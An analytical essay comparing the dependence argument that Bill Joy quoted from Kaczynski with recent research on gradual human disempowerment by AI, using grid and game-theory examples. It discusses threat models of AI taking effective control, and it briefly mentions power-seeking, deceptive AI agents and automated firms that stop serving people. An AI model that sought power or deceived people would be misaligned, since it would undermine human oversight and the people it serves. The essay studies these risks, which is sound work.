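# Handing decisions to machines: Bill Joy's 2000 essay and its dependence argument compared with recent accounts of gradual disempowerment

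## Which texts are being compared, and how are they connected?

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over society through many small steps, with no coordinated seizure of power by AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept under that name. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another to AI because each handover makes sense at the time, and eventually people can no longer change where society is heading. Most writing on the dangers of AI describes something more sudden, an attack in which somebody uses an AI system as a weapon or a system with its own goals turns on its builders.

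People worried about gradual disempowerment before the term existed. In April 2000 the American technology magazine *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. In it, Joy reprinted a passage by someone else, who argued that people could drift into depending on machines until they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. At first sight, this passage (the dependence argument, for short) closely resembles the papers researchers have published on the subject since 2023. How far the resemblance goes depends on details, beginning with who wrote each text and which of the others they had read.

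### Joy's essay

Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, then a large maker of computers for business and research. *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (The Register, 2000) credited him with the text editor vi, Berkeley Unix (an influential version of the Unix operating system) and a share in the design of several processors. His standing made his warning about computers newsworthy, and the press covered it before the April cover date because the issue went on sale in March.

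Joy feared three technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building materials and devices at the scale of atoms) and robotics, which for him included machines more intelligent than people. He thought them more dangerous than nuclear weapons because more people could use them. Building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large industrial plants, so in practice only a government can do it. A news report on the website of IATP, an American policy institute, quotes Joy's warning that accidents and abuses of the new technologies would be "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". He also feared that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, so that a single mistake could spread on its own.

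Joy therefore neither originated the dependence argument nor made it his chief concern. The Register complained at the time that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on one quotation when the essay's main thesis was about destructive self-replication. That seems a fair description of the essay, so a comparison with the recent literature has to focus on a part of it that Joy did not make central.

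### Where the passage came from

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a technology conference. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In the book, Kurzweil predicted that computers would match the memory capacity and computing speed of the human brain by around 2020, and that people would have to merge with their technology to keep up with it. Under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", he quoted three long paragraphs without introduction and named their author, Theodore Kaczynski, only on the next page.

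Kaczynski, a former mathematician, was the Unabomber. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured more than twenty with bombs, many sent by post. In 1995 he promised to stop the killings if a major newspaper published his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and *The Washington Post* printed it that September. The three paragraphs come from this manifesto. In them, Kaczynski assumes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that can do everything better than people can, and he describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the dependence argument, people let the machines decide. In the second, the elite case, a small group keeps control of the machines and everyone else becomes unnecessary.

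Kurzweil writes that he was surprised by how much of Kaczynski's manifesto he agreed with. He finds it persuasive on the damage done by industrial technology, but he considers its remedy of giving up technology and returning to nature neither compelling nor feasible, because too little nature remains and there are too many people. In the book's running conversation with an imagined reader, the reader asks whether humanity is already where Kaczynski says it will end up, since so much would stop working if the computers stopped. Kurzweil replies that people already depend on computers in this way, but that machine intelligence has not yet arrived. The reader then objects that quoting a bomber discredits everyone else who shares the worry, and Kurzweil agrees that the objection is legitimate.

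Joy quoted this one passage from Kaczynski in full and saw "some merit in the reasoning," although one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane.

Most people who know the dependence argument got it from Joy, an alarmed engineer, who took it from Kurzweil, an optimist, who took it from Kaczynski, a terrorist. The three agreed on little else. Kaczynski wanted to bring down industrial society, Kurzweil wanted people to merge with machines, and Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up certain technologies and the knowledge behind them. The passage doesn't commit readers to any of these aims, and they can judge its reasoning without adopting Kaczynski's politics, as Kurzweil and Joy did.

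### The later texts

The AI researcher Paul Christiano anticipated the recent literature in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). It describes a slow catastrophe in which machine learning keeps getting better at delivering what people can measure, at the expense of what they want. Christiano thought a sudden loss of control unlikely.

Four fuller accounts followed. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between companies and between countries would lead people to cede more and more decisions to AI systems, and that the most widespread systems would tend to be selfish. That June, Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classified the harms AI could do to a whole society according to who is accountable for them. They illustrate the first type, for which no person or institution is primarily responsible, with a story about a "production web", a group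 of fully automated companies that trade with one another, need nothing from people and eventually stop serving them. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished "decisive" risk from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms wear down economic and political structures until some event triggers a collapse. Kulveit and his five co-authors published their long paper in January 2025. A conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in the field.

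These accounts differ in the process they describe. Hendrycks expects AI agents that deceive people and seek power, and Christiano also allows for systems that try to expand their own influence. Kasirzadeh's account ends in a sudden collapse, even if the causes build up slowly. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people can be disempowered because they and their institutions follow ordinary incentives, without power-seeking machines or a triggering event. This account is closest to the passage in Joy's essay, which also rules out people deliberately handing over power or machines deliberately seizing it.

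### The argument of Kulveit and colleagues in outline

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on six claims. The first is that people live within large societal systems, above all the economy, culture and the state, which they influence and which shape their lives in return. These systems are now fairly well aligned, meaning they broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this. The second is that two things keep them aligned: deliberate action by people, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought. The third is that as this dependence shrinks, people lose some of their influence through both, and the systems may drift away from what people want. The fourth is that AI systems may follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. The fifth is that trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to obtain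 favourable laws and the laws to obtain more wealth. The sixth is that if all this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Their standard for "aligned" is modest. They assume only that some mechanisms now pull economies and governments towards what people want, not that these institutions are just or satisfy everybody. Most of the disagreement is likely to be about the third claim. Someone can grant that societies have so far depended on human work and still think that votes and laws alone could keep institutions aligned if that work went away.

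That objection depends on the difference between the two mechanisms in the second claim. Explicit control is the deliberate steering of a societal system, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it needs their work, taxes or cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues' example of coffee illustrates both. Customers who stop buying from a company because of how it treats its growers are exercising explicit control, and so are baristas who go on strike. But on most days the coffee arrives without anyone steering the supply chain, which needs people as both workers and customers. Farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas do their part mainly because it pays them, and customers have money to spend mainly because other people pay for their work.

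If AI systems and robots did all of this work, a strike would lose its force because nobody's absence would matter. A boycott would also lose some of its force if customers had lost their wages and were buying little anyway. People's implicit influence would disappear too, without anyone having to decide to abolish it.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the coffee example is a simplification, since real markets, including the coffee trade, have problems such as monopolies and costs that fall on outsiders. They think implicit alignment is the more important mechanism, and the easier one to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This is reasonable, but it makes their own case harder to support, because the effect of something that has always been present is hard to measure. The evidence has to come from partial examples, such as states that rely on oil revenue and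 depend less than others on taxing their citizens.

### Who cites whom

The citations do not show that the later authors took their argument from Joy, despite the similarity. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Critch and Russell include Joy, Kurzweil or Kaczynski in their reference lists. Kulveit and colleagues open their survey of earlier philosophy with a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. Critch and Russell start much earlier, with Samuel Butler's 1863 article on machines and evolution and Karel Čapek's 1920 robot play. They then cite warnings by Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good from between 1951 and 1966, and skip from there to the present century.

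Joy's essay is indirectly connected to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues through Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom cites both Joy's essay and Kurzweil's book, notes that the controversy over the essay had drawn attention to some of the dangers he discusses, and thanks Joy for conversations about the paper. Kulveit and colleagues, however, take a different idea from Bostrom. He used the word "whimper" for a future in which humanity's potential is gradually lost, and one of his whimpers comes from evolution. If digital minds can copy themselves almost instantly and compete for resources, those that spend some of their resources on things they merely enjoy (Bostrom calls them hobbyists) will lose ground to those that spend everything on being productive, and in time the things that people value may disappear. This loss comes from competition and doesn't involve people handing decisions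 to machines because the machines decide better.

Bostrom also distinguishes two ways a group can lose such a competition. Its share of a growing total may shrink, or its possessions may dwindle in absolute terms until it dies out. Kulveit and colleagues draw a very similar distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence while staying well off, and absolute disempowerment, in which they lose even the means to meet basic needs. They do not credit the distinction to Bostrom, but judging by the texts, he would be a better candidate than Joy if one had to name a precursor from around 2000.

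Even so, some of the parallels with the older passage are close. Kaczynski wrote that people would be unable to turn the machines off because doing so "would amount to suicide". In Critch and Russell's story, the automated companies become so necessary for basic needs that humanity cannot stop them from operating. These similarities don't prove influence. Writers who start from very capable machines and people who find them useful may well reach the same conclusion independently, and older sources such as Butler and Wiener were available to everyone. The missing citation doesn't prove independence either, since Joy's essay was famous and an academic author might share the qualms of Kurzweil's imagined reader about quoting a murderer. If the two generations did reach their conclusions separately, their agreement is slightly stronger evidence that they are right than if one had copied the other,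 though people can also make the same mistake independently.

Both generations of writers were reasoning about machines more capable than those of their day. When Kurzweil wrote, computers could not summarise a film, and he thought they were only just becoming able to tell a dog from a cat. As of December 2026, AI agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Kaczynski's starting assumption, that machines do everything better than people, still exceeds what AI can do, but by much less than it did in 2000.

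## How does the argument that Joy quoted work, step by step?

The dependence argument fills a single paragraph, with a shorter one before it to set the scene. Kaczynski, in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, ran its steps together, and they are easier to judge one at a time:

1. Computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people, so machines do all the work.
2. Society and its problems grow more and more complex.
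3. People let machines make more and more of their decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
4. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently.
5. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".
6. The machines are therefore in effective control.

The conclusion depends on both of the claims just before it. If people could no longer make the decisions but could live without the machines, they could still switch everything off and accept a poorer life. If they needed the machines but still understood the decisions, they could overrule the bad ones. Only people who can do neither have, in Kaczynski's words, "no practical choice". "Effective control" here describes the options people have left, so the argument doesn't require the machines to have goals of their own.

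Kaczynski explicitly denies that the machines would seize power or that humanity would voluntarily hand it over. He raises the objection that people would never be so foolish, and answers that they could drift into dependence on machines through a series of steps, each chosen for a good reason, without anyone choosing the end result. The passage is easy to misread as a story about a robot uprising. The engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel, who answered Joy's essay almost line by line within weeks, read it that way and remarked in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000) that somebody had been watching too many Frankenstein and Terminator films.

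The economist Alfred Kahn described this pattern in 1966 as the tyranny of small decisions. In an extract reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), he imagines a hundred consumers who each choose some option. Their purchases add up to one large decision by the market, and Kahn points out that the same people might have voted against it if asked.

Kaczynski uses the car as an example of dependence in a part of the manifesto that Kurzweil and Joy did not reprint. The first cars took nothing away from people who preferred to walk. But as more people bought cars, cities spread out until most residents lived too far from their jobs and shops to walk, and had to drive or take public transport. In the passage Joy quoted, people become dependent because decisions get harder. The car example adds that other people's choices can make them dependent by rearranging the world around them,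 even if driving stays simple.

Kahn's version of the problem also suggests a remedy, which is to vote on the large decision before the small ones settle it. The quoted passage doesn't explain why nobody would do this. Elsewhere in the manifesto, Kaczynski suggests that technology threatens freedom in so many ways at once that people lose heart and stop resisting, but he gives little evidence for this.

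### An example: running a power grid

Suppose a company that runs a regional power grid has 50 people in its control room, five for each of ten kinds of decision, and the region has 100 power cuts a year. Software becomes available that makes each kind of decision better than the staff do. Each time the company hands one kind of decision to the software, power cuts fall by 5% and five people lose their jobs.

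| Kinds of decision delegated | Power cuts a year | Control-room staff | Kinds of decision people still make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 95 | 45 | 9 |
| 5 | 77 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the company first hands the forecasting of the next day's demand to software. If the software failed the following month, the company could still run the whole grid by hand, because the remaining 45 people worked alongside the forecasters and know roughly what they did. A poor forecast would mostly mean an expensive day.

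After five delegations, the software also schedules the power stations and their maintenance, controls the voltage and buys reserve power. The 25 people left can still reroute electricity around an overloaded line and restore supply after a storm. Without the software, they could perhaps keep power on for the hospitals and waterworks, but not for the whole region. After ten delegations, nobody works in the control room, so switching off the software would shut down the grid.

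By the company's own standard, every one of these decisions was right, and customers have 40% fewer power cuts. But the trade-off worsened with time. The first delegation prevented five power cuts a year and barely reduced the company's ability to manage without the software. The tenth prevented about three, and with it the company lost the last people who could run any part of the grid by hand. A manager who looks only at power cuts sees an improvement both times.

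So far the example leaves out Kaczynski's claim about complexity. The staff lost control because they lost their jobs, and the company could hire and train new people if it were willing to wait and pay. But suppose that after the fifth delegation it had used its better software to connect a million rooftop solar panels and home batteries, each needing adjustment every few seconds. Even five thousand well-trained people couldn't do that work. To go back to manual control, the company would also have to disconnect the panels, and by then the region may need their electricity. The most interesting part of the argument seems to be that delegation, besides leaving people out of practice, can allow them to build things that only machines can run.

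Kurzweil imagined all the world's computers stopping at once. In 1960, he writes, a few thousand scientists would have waited longer for their printouts. In 1999, power distribution would have failed first, followed by nearly all trucks, trains and aircraft, telephones, wage payments and bank withdrawals. He thought people were wrong to take comfort in being able to unplug the computers, because they had come to depend on them.

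### Where the premises are weak

Kaczynski never defines "better". The grid company counts power cuts, but it could also measure costs or pollution, or track which customers lose power. Software might reduce total power cuts by 5% and still leave a few villages worse off than before.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper on AI and human choice, restates the premise with self-driving cars, where the measure of performance is clearer. It cites a study of insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars did significantly better than human drivers, and notes that such differences have led some people to ask whether humans have an obligation to stop driving. It then asks why anyone would insist on human doctors, pilots or lawyers once machines were better at those jobs too.

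Driving is a favourable case for the argument because nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and the passenger still chooses the destination. A judge or a minister, however, often has to decide what to aim for, and people who disagree about the aim will disagree about whether a machine decided well. The premise is therefore much more convincing for decisions about means than about ends. If people delegated only the means, they might end up depending on machines that still served the aims people had chosen.

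Kaczynski could reply that whoever controls the means also limits the choice of ends. For example, a government that wanted to close a power station would have to rely on the grid software to predict whether the lights would stay on, and nobody would be able to check the prediction. That reply is plausible, but it adds a step that the passage doesn't include.

Another weakness is that Kaczynski treats "the human race" as a single decision-maker. In the grid example, the managers decide, the controllers lose their jobs, and nobody consults the customers, who would suffer most if the grid failed. These divisions make drift easier, because the people who gain from a delegation may not be the ones who carry the risk. But they also make drift less uniform, which weakens the argument. One region may keep its control room staffed while its neighbour does not, and people from the first could help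 the second.

Finally, the passage gives better results as the only motive for handing decisions to machines. The grid company also wanted to save on wages, so it might have bought the software even if the results were no better. Earlier in the manifesto, Kaczynski observes that small businesses often have to adopt a new technology to remain competitive. He doesn't repeat the point when he discusses intelligent machines, so readers of Joy's essay never saw it.

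Critics at the time mostly addressed other points. In *Bill Joy's Fears*, Kilty (2000) thought it was too late to worry about dependence. People have relied on animals and crops for thousands of years, he wrote, and the Earth could not support anything like its present population without technology. That is true, but the dependence argument is about relying on something that also makes the decisions, and Kilty's examples, such as crops, involve only reliance.

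Toth-Fejel asked why dependence should be certain, and pointed to the Amish, a religious community in North America that rejects much modern technology. Their example shows that a determined group can refuse, but it doesn't refute Kaczynski, who claims only that humanity "might easily" drift into dependence. Toth-Fejel's more serious objection is that if people learn enough about intelligence to build it into machines, they will also learn how to make themselves more intelligent, and then the decisions need never become too complex for them. This requires the improvements to people to arrive about as early as the improvements to machines and keep pace with them, but he gives no reason to expect that.

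### What if machines are better at most things, but not all?

The opening assumption is extreme, and Kaczynski knew it might be false. In the paragraph after the ones Joy reprinted, he supposes that computer scientists fail to develop artificial intelligence and human work remains necessary. He expects machines to take over the simpler tasks anyway, leaving a growing surplus of less able workers and increasing demands on everyone who still has a job. In this case, he doesn't predict that machines end up in control.

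Much of the dependence argument would still hold, however, if machines were better than people at only some tasks. People delegate one kind of decision at a time, so they will hand demand forecasting to a machine that does it better, even if it can't write a poem or repair a cable. Society can also depend on machines that are worse than people at almost everything, as it already did on the computers whose failure Kurzweil imagined in 1999.

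The claim that decisions become too complex for people still holds in part, depending on which tasks people keep. If they keep the job of checking the machines' work and are good at it, they can still notice and reverse a bad decision, but not if they keep only unrelated tasks, such as climbing pylons.

The argument's conclusion is harder to defend if the system still needs human labour. Suppose the grid company has fully automated its control room but still needs crews to repair lines after storms. The crews couldn't run the grid, but they could refuse to repair it, so the company would have to take account of what they want. The dependence would then run both ways, and "effective control" would be too strong a description. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, some implicit alignment would remain, because the system would still need people's cooperation. How much would depend on how many people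 it needed and how easily it could replace them.

### The elite case

The other half of the passage also assumes that machines do everything better than people, but here people keep control of them. Kaczynski expects that ordinary people would control a few machines of their own, such as a car or a personal computer, while a "tiny elite" controlled the large systems. He thinks control is already divided this way, but that better techniques would give the elite more power over everyone else, and that the elite would no longer need anyone else's work.

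He describes three endings, according to the character of the elite:

- A ruthless elite may simply kill the rest of humanity.
- A humane elite may use propaganda, or psychological or biological methods, to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity dies out.
- An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may look after everybody. It meets people's physical needs, raises their children under hygienic psychological conditions, gives everyone a wholesome hobby, and provides "treatment" for anyone who is dissatisfied.

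The last ending is the mildest, but Kaczynski still considers it a catastrophe. People might be happy, he writes, but they would have the status of domestic animals. This judgement depends on a theory from much earlier in the manifesto, which Joy's essay leaves out. Kaczynski believed that people have a need, probably biological, to have goals, work towards them, and reach at least some of them with a degree of independence. He called this the power process. Without it, he thought, comfortable people become bored and demoralised, and the elite would have to re-engineer them to keep them content.

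In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) argues that Kaczynski, in his manifesto, counts the harms of technology and hardly any of its benefits, and never defends this way of counting. The criticism applies to the third ending, which many people might prefer to a life of hard and dangerous work. It has much less force against the dependence argument, because there Kaczynski admits that the machines' decisions bring better results. His argument requires this, since otherwise nobody would delegate decisions to machines.

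Moen also objects that Kaczynski recognises only two possible futures for a technological society, extinction or something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and gives no argument for narrowing the choice to these. Toth-Fejel had similarly complained of a false choice between machines that decide everything and people who stay in control. Both complaints are fair to the passage as Joy printed it but a little unfair to the manifesto, because two paragraphs later Kaczynski allows for mixtures, such as a society in which machines do everything important while people shine each other's shoes and drive each other around in taxis. He then says that his scenarios don't exhaust the possibilities. He does insist that he can think of no plausible future that is more palatable, but he offers little support for this.

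The two cases are also harder to keep apart than Kaczynski suggests. An elite that runs the large systems is tempted, like everyone else, to hand decisions to the machines, because the machines' decisions bring better results for the elite too. If the dependence argument is sound, the elite should gradually lose control in the same way, and the second case would turn into the first. Kaczynski doesn't say what would prevent this.

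Kilty also attacked the elite case. He argued that politicians would make sure they belonged to any such elite, and that they get their power from voters. He added that the most technologically advanced economy on Earth was having trouble finding enough workers, so the masses could hardly be superfluous. The labour shortage was good evidence that workers were still needed in 2000, but Kaczynski's claim is conditional on machines that can do all the work, and the shortage shows only that such machines did not yet exist. Kilty's point about voters is harder to dismiss, because it would hold even after machines had taken over all the work, provided that votes still gave people power over politicians.

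### What Joy did with the passage

Joy took the passage to be about unintended consequences. He cited bacteria that became resistant to antibiotics and mosquitoes that became resistant to the insecticide DDT, and argued that complex systems contain so much interaction and feedback that nobody can predict what a change will do. This only partly matches Kaczynski's dependence argument, in which the machines work as intended and the trouble arises because they work well.

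The antibiotics do fit in one respect, because resistance builds up from many prescriptions that each seemed sensible. Kilty unintentionally gives an example. He took penicillin every day for years after having rheumatic fever as a child. An army doctor was horrified and called him a petri dish for resistant bacteria, but his family doctor later thought he should never have stopped taking it. Kilty concluded that whether a treatment counts as overuse or prudence depends on who is judging.

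Joy would show friends the passage in Kurzweil's book and watch their reactions when they learned who had written it. He also flew to Los Angeles for dinner with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. According to Joy, Hillis was responding to Kurzweil's prospect of humans merging with robots, so his answer shouldn't be read as a verdict on Kaczynski. Applied to the dependence argument, it would not be reassuring, because people who get used to each step have less reason to stop before the next one.

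Hillis later wrote about dependence in terms that come close to Kaczynski's. His contribution to Edge's *How Is the Internet Changing the Way You Think?* (2010) describes the computer systems behind truck fleets, airlines, pipelines, hospitals and stock trading as one entangled system that makes many everyday decisions. He wrote that people had delegated many of their choices to machines and created a world beyond their own understanding, in which they were "not entirely in control". Another of his essays, the Long Now Foundation's *The Enlightenment Is Dead Long Live the Entanglement*, adds that corporations and governments can also grow more powerful than the people who created them, and in many senses have goals of their own. Hillis's argument doesn't require machines that are better than people at everything. It also allows for people to lose control without any machine gaining it, a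 possibility that Kaczynski's choice between human control and machine control leaves out.

Joy came closest to making the argument his own in a sentence about "small, individually sensible advances" that together lead to great power and great danger. But he meant technical advances, not decisions that people hand to machines. He then moved on to his main fears, self-copying products and mass destruction by small groups, and hardly returned to the question of who makes the decisions.

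One later passage does describe drift, though it concerns people. Joy recalls that the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, continued after Germany's defeat had removed its original purpose. He thought momentum was the most likely reason. He explains the decision to drop the bomb on Japan by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that nobody had "the courage or the foresight to say no". Unlike people in Kaczynski's final stage, though, the physicists could have stopped, and the country would have kept working without their bomb.

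Joy's change of subject also affected his remedy, relinquishment. It makes some sense against a microbe or a self-copying machine that a single person could release. It fits the dependence argument poorly, because there the danger comes from useful software that works well, and no single piece of it is worth banning.

### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil dealt with the passage more directly than Joy did. He accepted that machines would surpass people, and he used a ladder of skills to explain how. He argued that automation had always removed jobs at the bottom and created new ones at the top, and that education had helped people climb. At some point, he thought, the jobs at the top would require skills that no human could learn. His solution was to merge humans with the technology.

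He also thought the gains were worth the risk, though he admitted he could not easily demonstrate this. The gain he cared about most was the expansion of the human mind, which he called a spiritual quest. When the imagined reader in his book asks whether he would risk the survival of the human race for that, he answers, "Yeah, basically". He adds that society as a whole is taking this course for the material benefits, which is close to Kaczynski's claim that people delegate because the results are better. He thought the advance of technology could not be stopped, but that people could still influence its direction.

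Merging with machines would answer the claim that decisions become too complex for people, as long as the merged person still counts as a person. It would not reduce the dependence, since someone who thinks partly with a machine is even less able to switch it off. It would also help only those who accept it. In Kurzweil's own forecast for 2099, people without implants can't meaningfully join conversations with people who have them. The implant would be like the car in Kaczynski's example, optional at first and close to compulsory once enough other people had one.

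## Do people hand decisions over because machines decide better, or because competition forces them to?

In the passage Joy quoted, people delegate only because the machines' decisions bring better results. If that is the only reason, they can stop once they think the results aren't worth the dependence. Stopping is harder if competition forces them to delegate, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that doesn't, whatever its managers think about dependence.

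Joy discussed competition to explain why people build dangerous technologies. He observed that governments had largely developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit, under "manifold financial incentives and competitive pressures". He didn't apply the point to delegation, although the pressures that lead one company to build a machine could easily lead another to let it make decisions. He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec on competition between robot industries, but that passage concerns what people could still afford to buy.

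Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading University, had come closer three years earlier. His book *March of the Machines* (1997) argued that economic incentives drive automation and that arms races would push armies to give their weapons more autonomy. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, published the day after the book, Warwick (1997) imagined a defence system that responds to attacks without human action. An intelligent version might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy had one too, and the side with the more intelligent system would win. He answered the objection that people could always switch the machines off by saying that this would leave their side very vulnerable.

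Warwick's generals might be able to run their own defences and still not dare to switch off their machines, because the enemy's would stay on. Rivalry could therefore stop people from taking decisions back long before those decisions became too complex for them, which was the reason Kaczynski gave. Warwick didn't develop the idea, and ended his article with a forecast of slavery and human farms.

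### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each earns a profit of 10 while people make the decisions. Either firm could hand those decisions to software that responds to customers faster. If only one does, it takes customers from the other and earns 14, while its rival earns 4. If both do, neither gains customers, both pay for the software, and each earns 8.

| | Firm B keeps people deciding | Firm B delegates |
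|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps people deciding** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **Firm A delegates** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Firm A's manager doesn't know what Firm B will do, but A earns 4 more by delegating either way. If B keeps people, A earns 14 by delegating and 10 by not delegating. If B delegates, A earns 8 by delegating and 4 by not delegating. B's manager can work out the same thing, so both firms delegate and earn 8 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping people. Neither manager can avoid this result alone, even if they both see it coming. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

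Someone who owned both firms would keep people in charge of both, because total profit is 20 if neither firm delegates, 18 if one does and 16 if both do.

Now suppose the government charges a firm 5 for delegating. A firm that delegates alone earns 9, when it could have earned 10 by keeping people. If both delegate, each earns 3, when it could have earned 4 by keeping people. Each firm now earns 1 more by keeping people whatever the other does, so both earn 10 and neither pays the charge. Any charge above 4 would have this effect, but it has to cover both firms. If only A has to pay, B still delegates and earns 14, while A still does best by keeping people and earns 4. If a government charged only its own country's firms, they could therefore lose business to foreign firms, so competition between states matters too.

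The result depends on the numbers. If the software is poor, a firm that delegates alone might earn 9 while its rival still earns 10, and then neither has a reason to start. If the software is so good that both firms earn 12 when both delegate, they still delegate, but now both gain, and someone who owned both would make the same choice. Kaczynski's explanation is then enough, because the firms would want the software even without a rival. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to ask whether an organisation without competitors would also delegate.

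The example also has firms choose only once, while real firms compete year after year and can respond to each other. If B answers A's delegation by delegating the following year, A earns 14, 8, 8 and 8 over four years, or 38 in total, compared with 40 if neither had delegated. A patient manager with one rival might decide not to delegate for that reason, but with a hundred rivals, it's much more likely that somebody will delegate first.

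A more serious limitation is that the game counts only profit. Two firms that earn 12 each may still lose the ability to operate without their software, and a single owner of both who cared only about profit would accept that dependence even without competition. Removing competition would therefore not be enough to prevent the drift Kaczynski described.

### The same problem with many firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyse a similar game with any number of firms. The harm in their model is lost consumer demand. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the wages it saves, but those workers then spend less, and every firm in the sector shares that loss.

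Let *s* be what a firm saves by automating one task, *d* the spending that the sector loses as a result, and *N* the number of firms. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty grows. Because each firm's share of the lost spending is only *d*/*N*, it automates a share (*s* − *d*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, whatever its rivals do. If the firms could decide together, they would automate a smaller share, (*s* − *d*)/*k*.

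Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an AI system that costs 30% of a worker's wage. If the wage is 100, a firm saves 70 on each task it automates. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income, so each automated task reduces the sector's sales by 35. Setting *k* at 100 gives the following results.

| Number of firms | Lost sales each firm bears per task it automates | Share of tasks each firm automates |
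|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35% |
| 2 | 17.5 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 66.5% |
| Very many | Almost 0 | Almost 70% |

As a group, the firms would do best by automating 35% in every row. In the most competitive market they automate about twice that much, even though every firm can foresee the loss. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, retraining workers narrows the gap, but only a tax on automation closes it. The tax has to equal the lost sales that a firm doesn't bear itself, which is 31.5 per task with ten firms.

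As in the two-firm game, the result depends on how good the technology is. If the AI system cost 85, two firms would leave every task to people, but three would automate some. The firms also choose only once, so the finding that no voluntary agreement would hold is less certain for a few firms that deal with each other for years.

The model leaves out loss of control, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to it. A power company that dismisses its last human controllers keeps all the savings, while the whole region shares the risk. So each company would delegate more decisions to machines than the region as a whole would choose, even if every manager understood the dependence argument.

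### Four incentives for firms

Competition is only one of four incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe for firms to adopt AI. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investments, supplies and the use of resources. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would then be at a disadvantage to firms that give the systems substantial control. This combines the two explanations, because competition puts pressure on a firm only if its rivals gain by delegating.

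Another incentive is that AI is easier to scale up. A human expert needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and retrain it quickly for new work. Investors may therefore prefer businesses that need few people, so even a manager content with a human staff could have trouble raising money.

Gaps in regulation also favour AI. Employers have to follow rules on minimum wages and safety, and employment brings income tax and social security contributions. Software brings few comparable costs. Suppose a clerk costs a company 50,000 a year, of which 12,000 goes on taxes and contributions. Software that does the same work for 40,000 costs more than the clerk's 38,000 in pay, but the company still saves 10,000 by buying it. The company could therefore gain from the switch even if the software made slightly worse decisions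 than the clerk.

The fourth incentive comes from expectations, which can be partly self-fulfilling. People who think machines will soon do a job have less reason to train for it, and companies have less reason to train them. If students stop learning to translate because they expect translation software to improve, companies will find fewer translators in five years and buy the software because of the shortage, even if it is not yet as good as a translator.

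Companies without rivals would also respond to the tax difference and the shortage of translators. So "competition" is too narrow a term for what Kulveit and colleagues describe, and Kaczynski was wrong to write that people would delegate "simply because" the results were better. But Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on general economic reasoning to support their claims about the four incentives, and don't measure how strong any of them is.

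### Why companies might prefer to deal with machines

In Critch and Russell's story of the production web, a company's trading partners add a pressure that the two-firm game leaves out. The story begins with software that advises managers, who find that it can direct their staff without them. Another version soon takes over engineering work. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job more quickly and cheaply than people. Life gets better in almost every country at first, because products become cheaper and most people who lose their jobs receive generous payments. Companies that want to keep their human workers can't match the prices of their automated competitors and fall behind.

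Automated companies then begin to favour one another because they can close deals faster. Suppose a builder's software requests steel prices from two suppliers. One supplier's software replies within a second, while the other's sales team replies the next day. If the builder makes thousands of such deals a day, it will stop asking the second supplier, even if that supplier's steel is just as good. So a company can lose business although its staff decide as well as any machine. Eventually, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply each other with everything they need.

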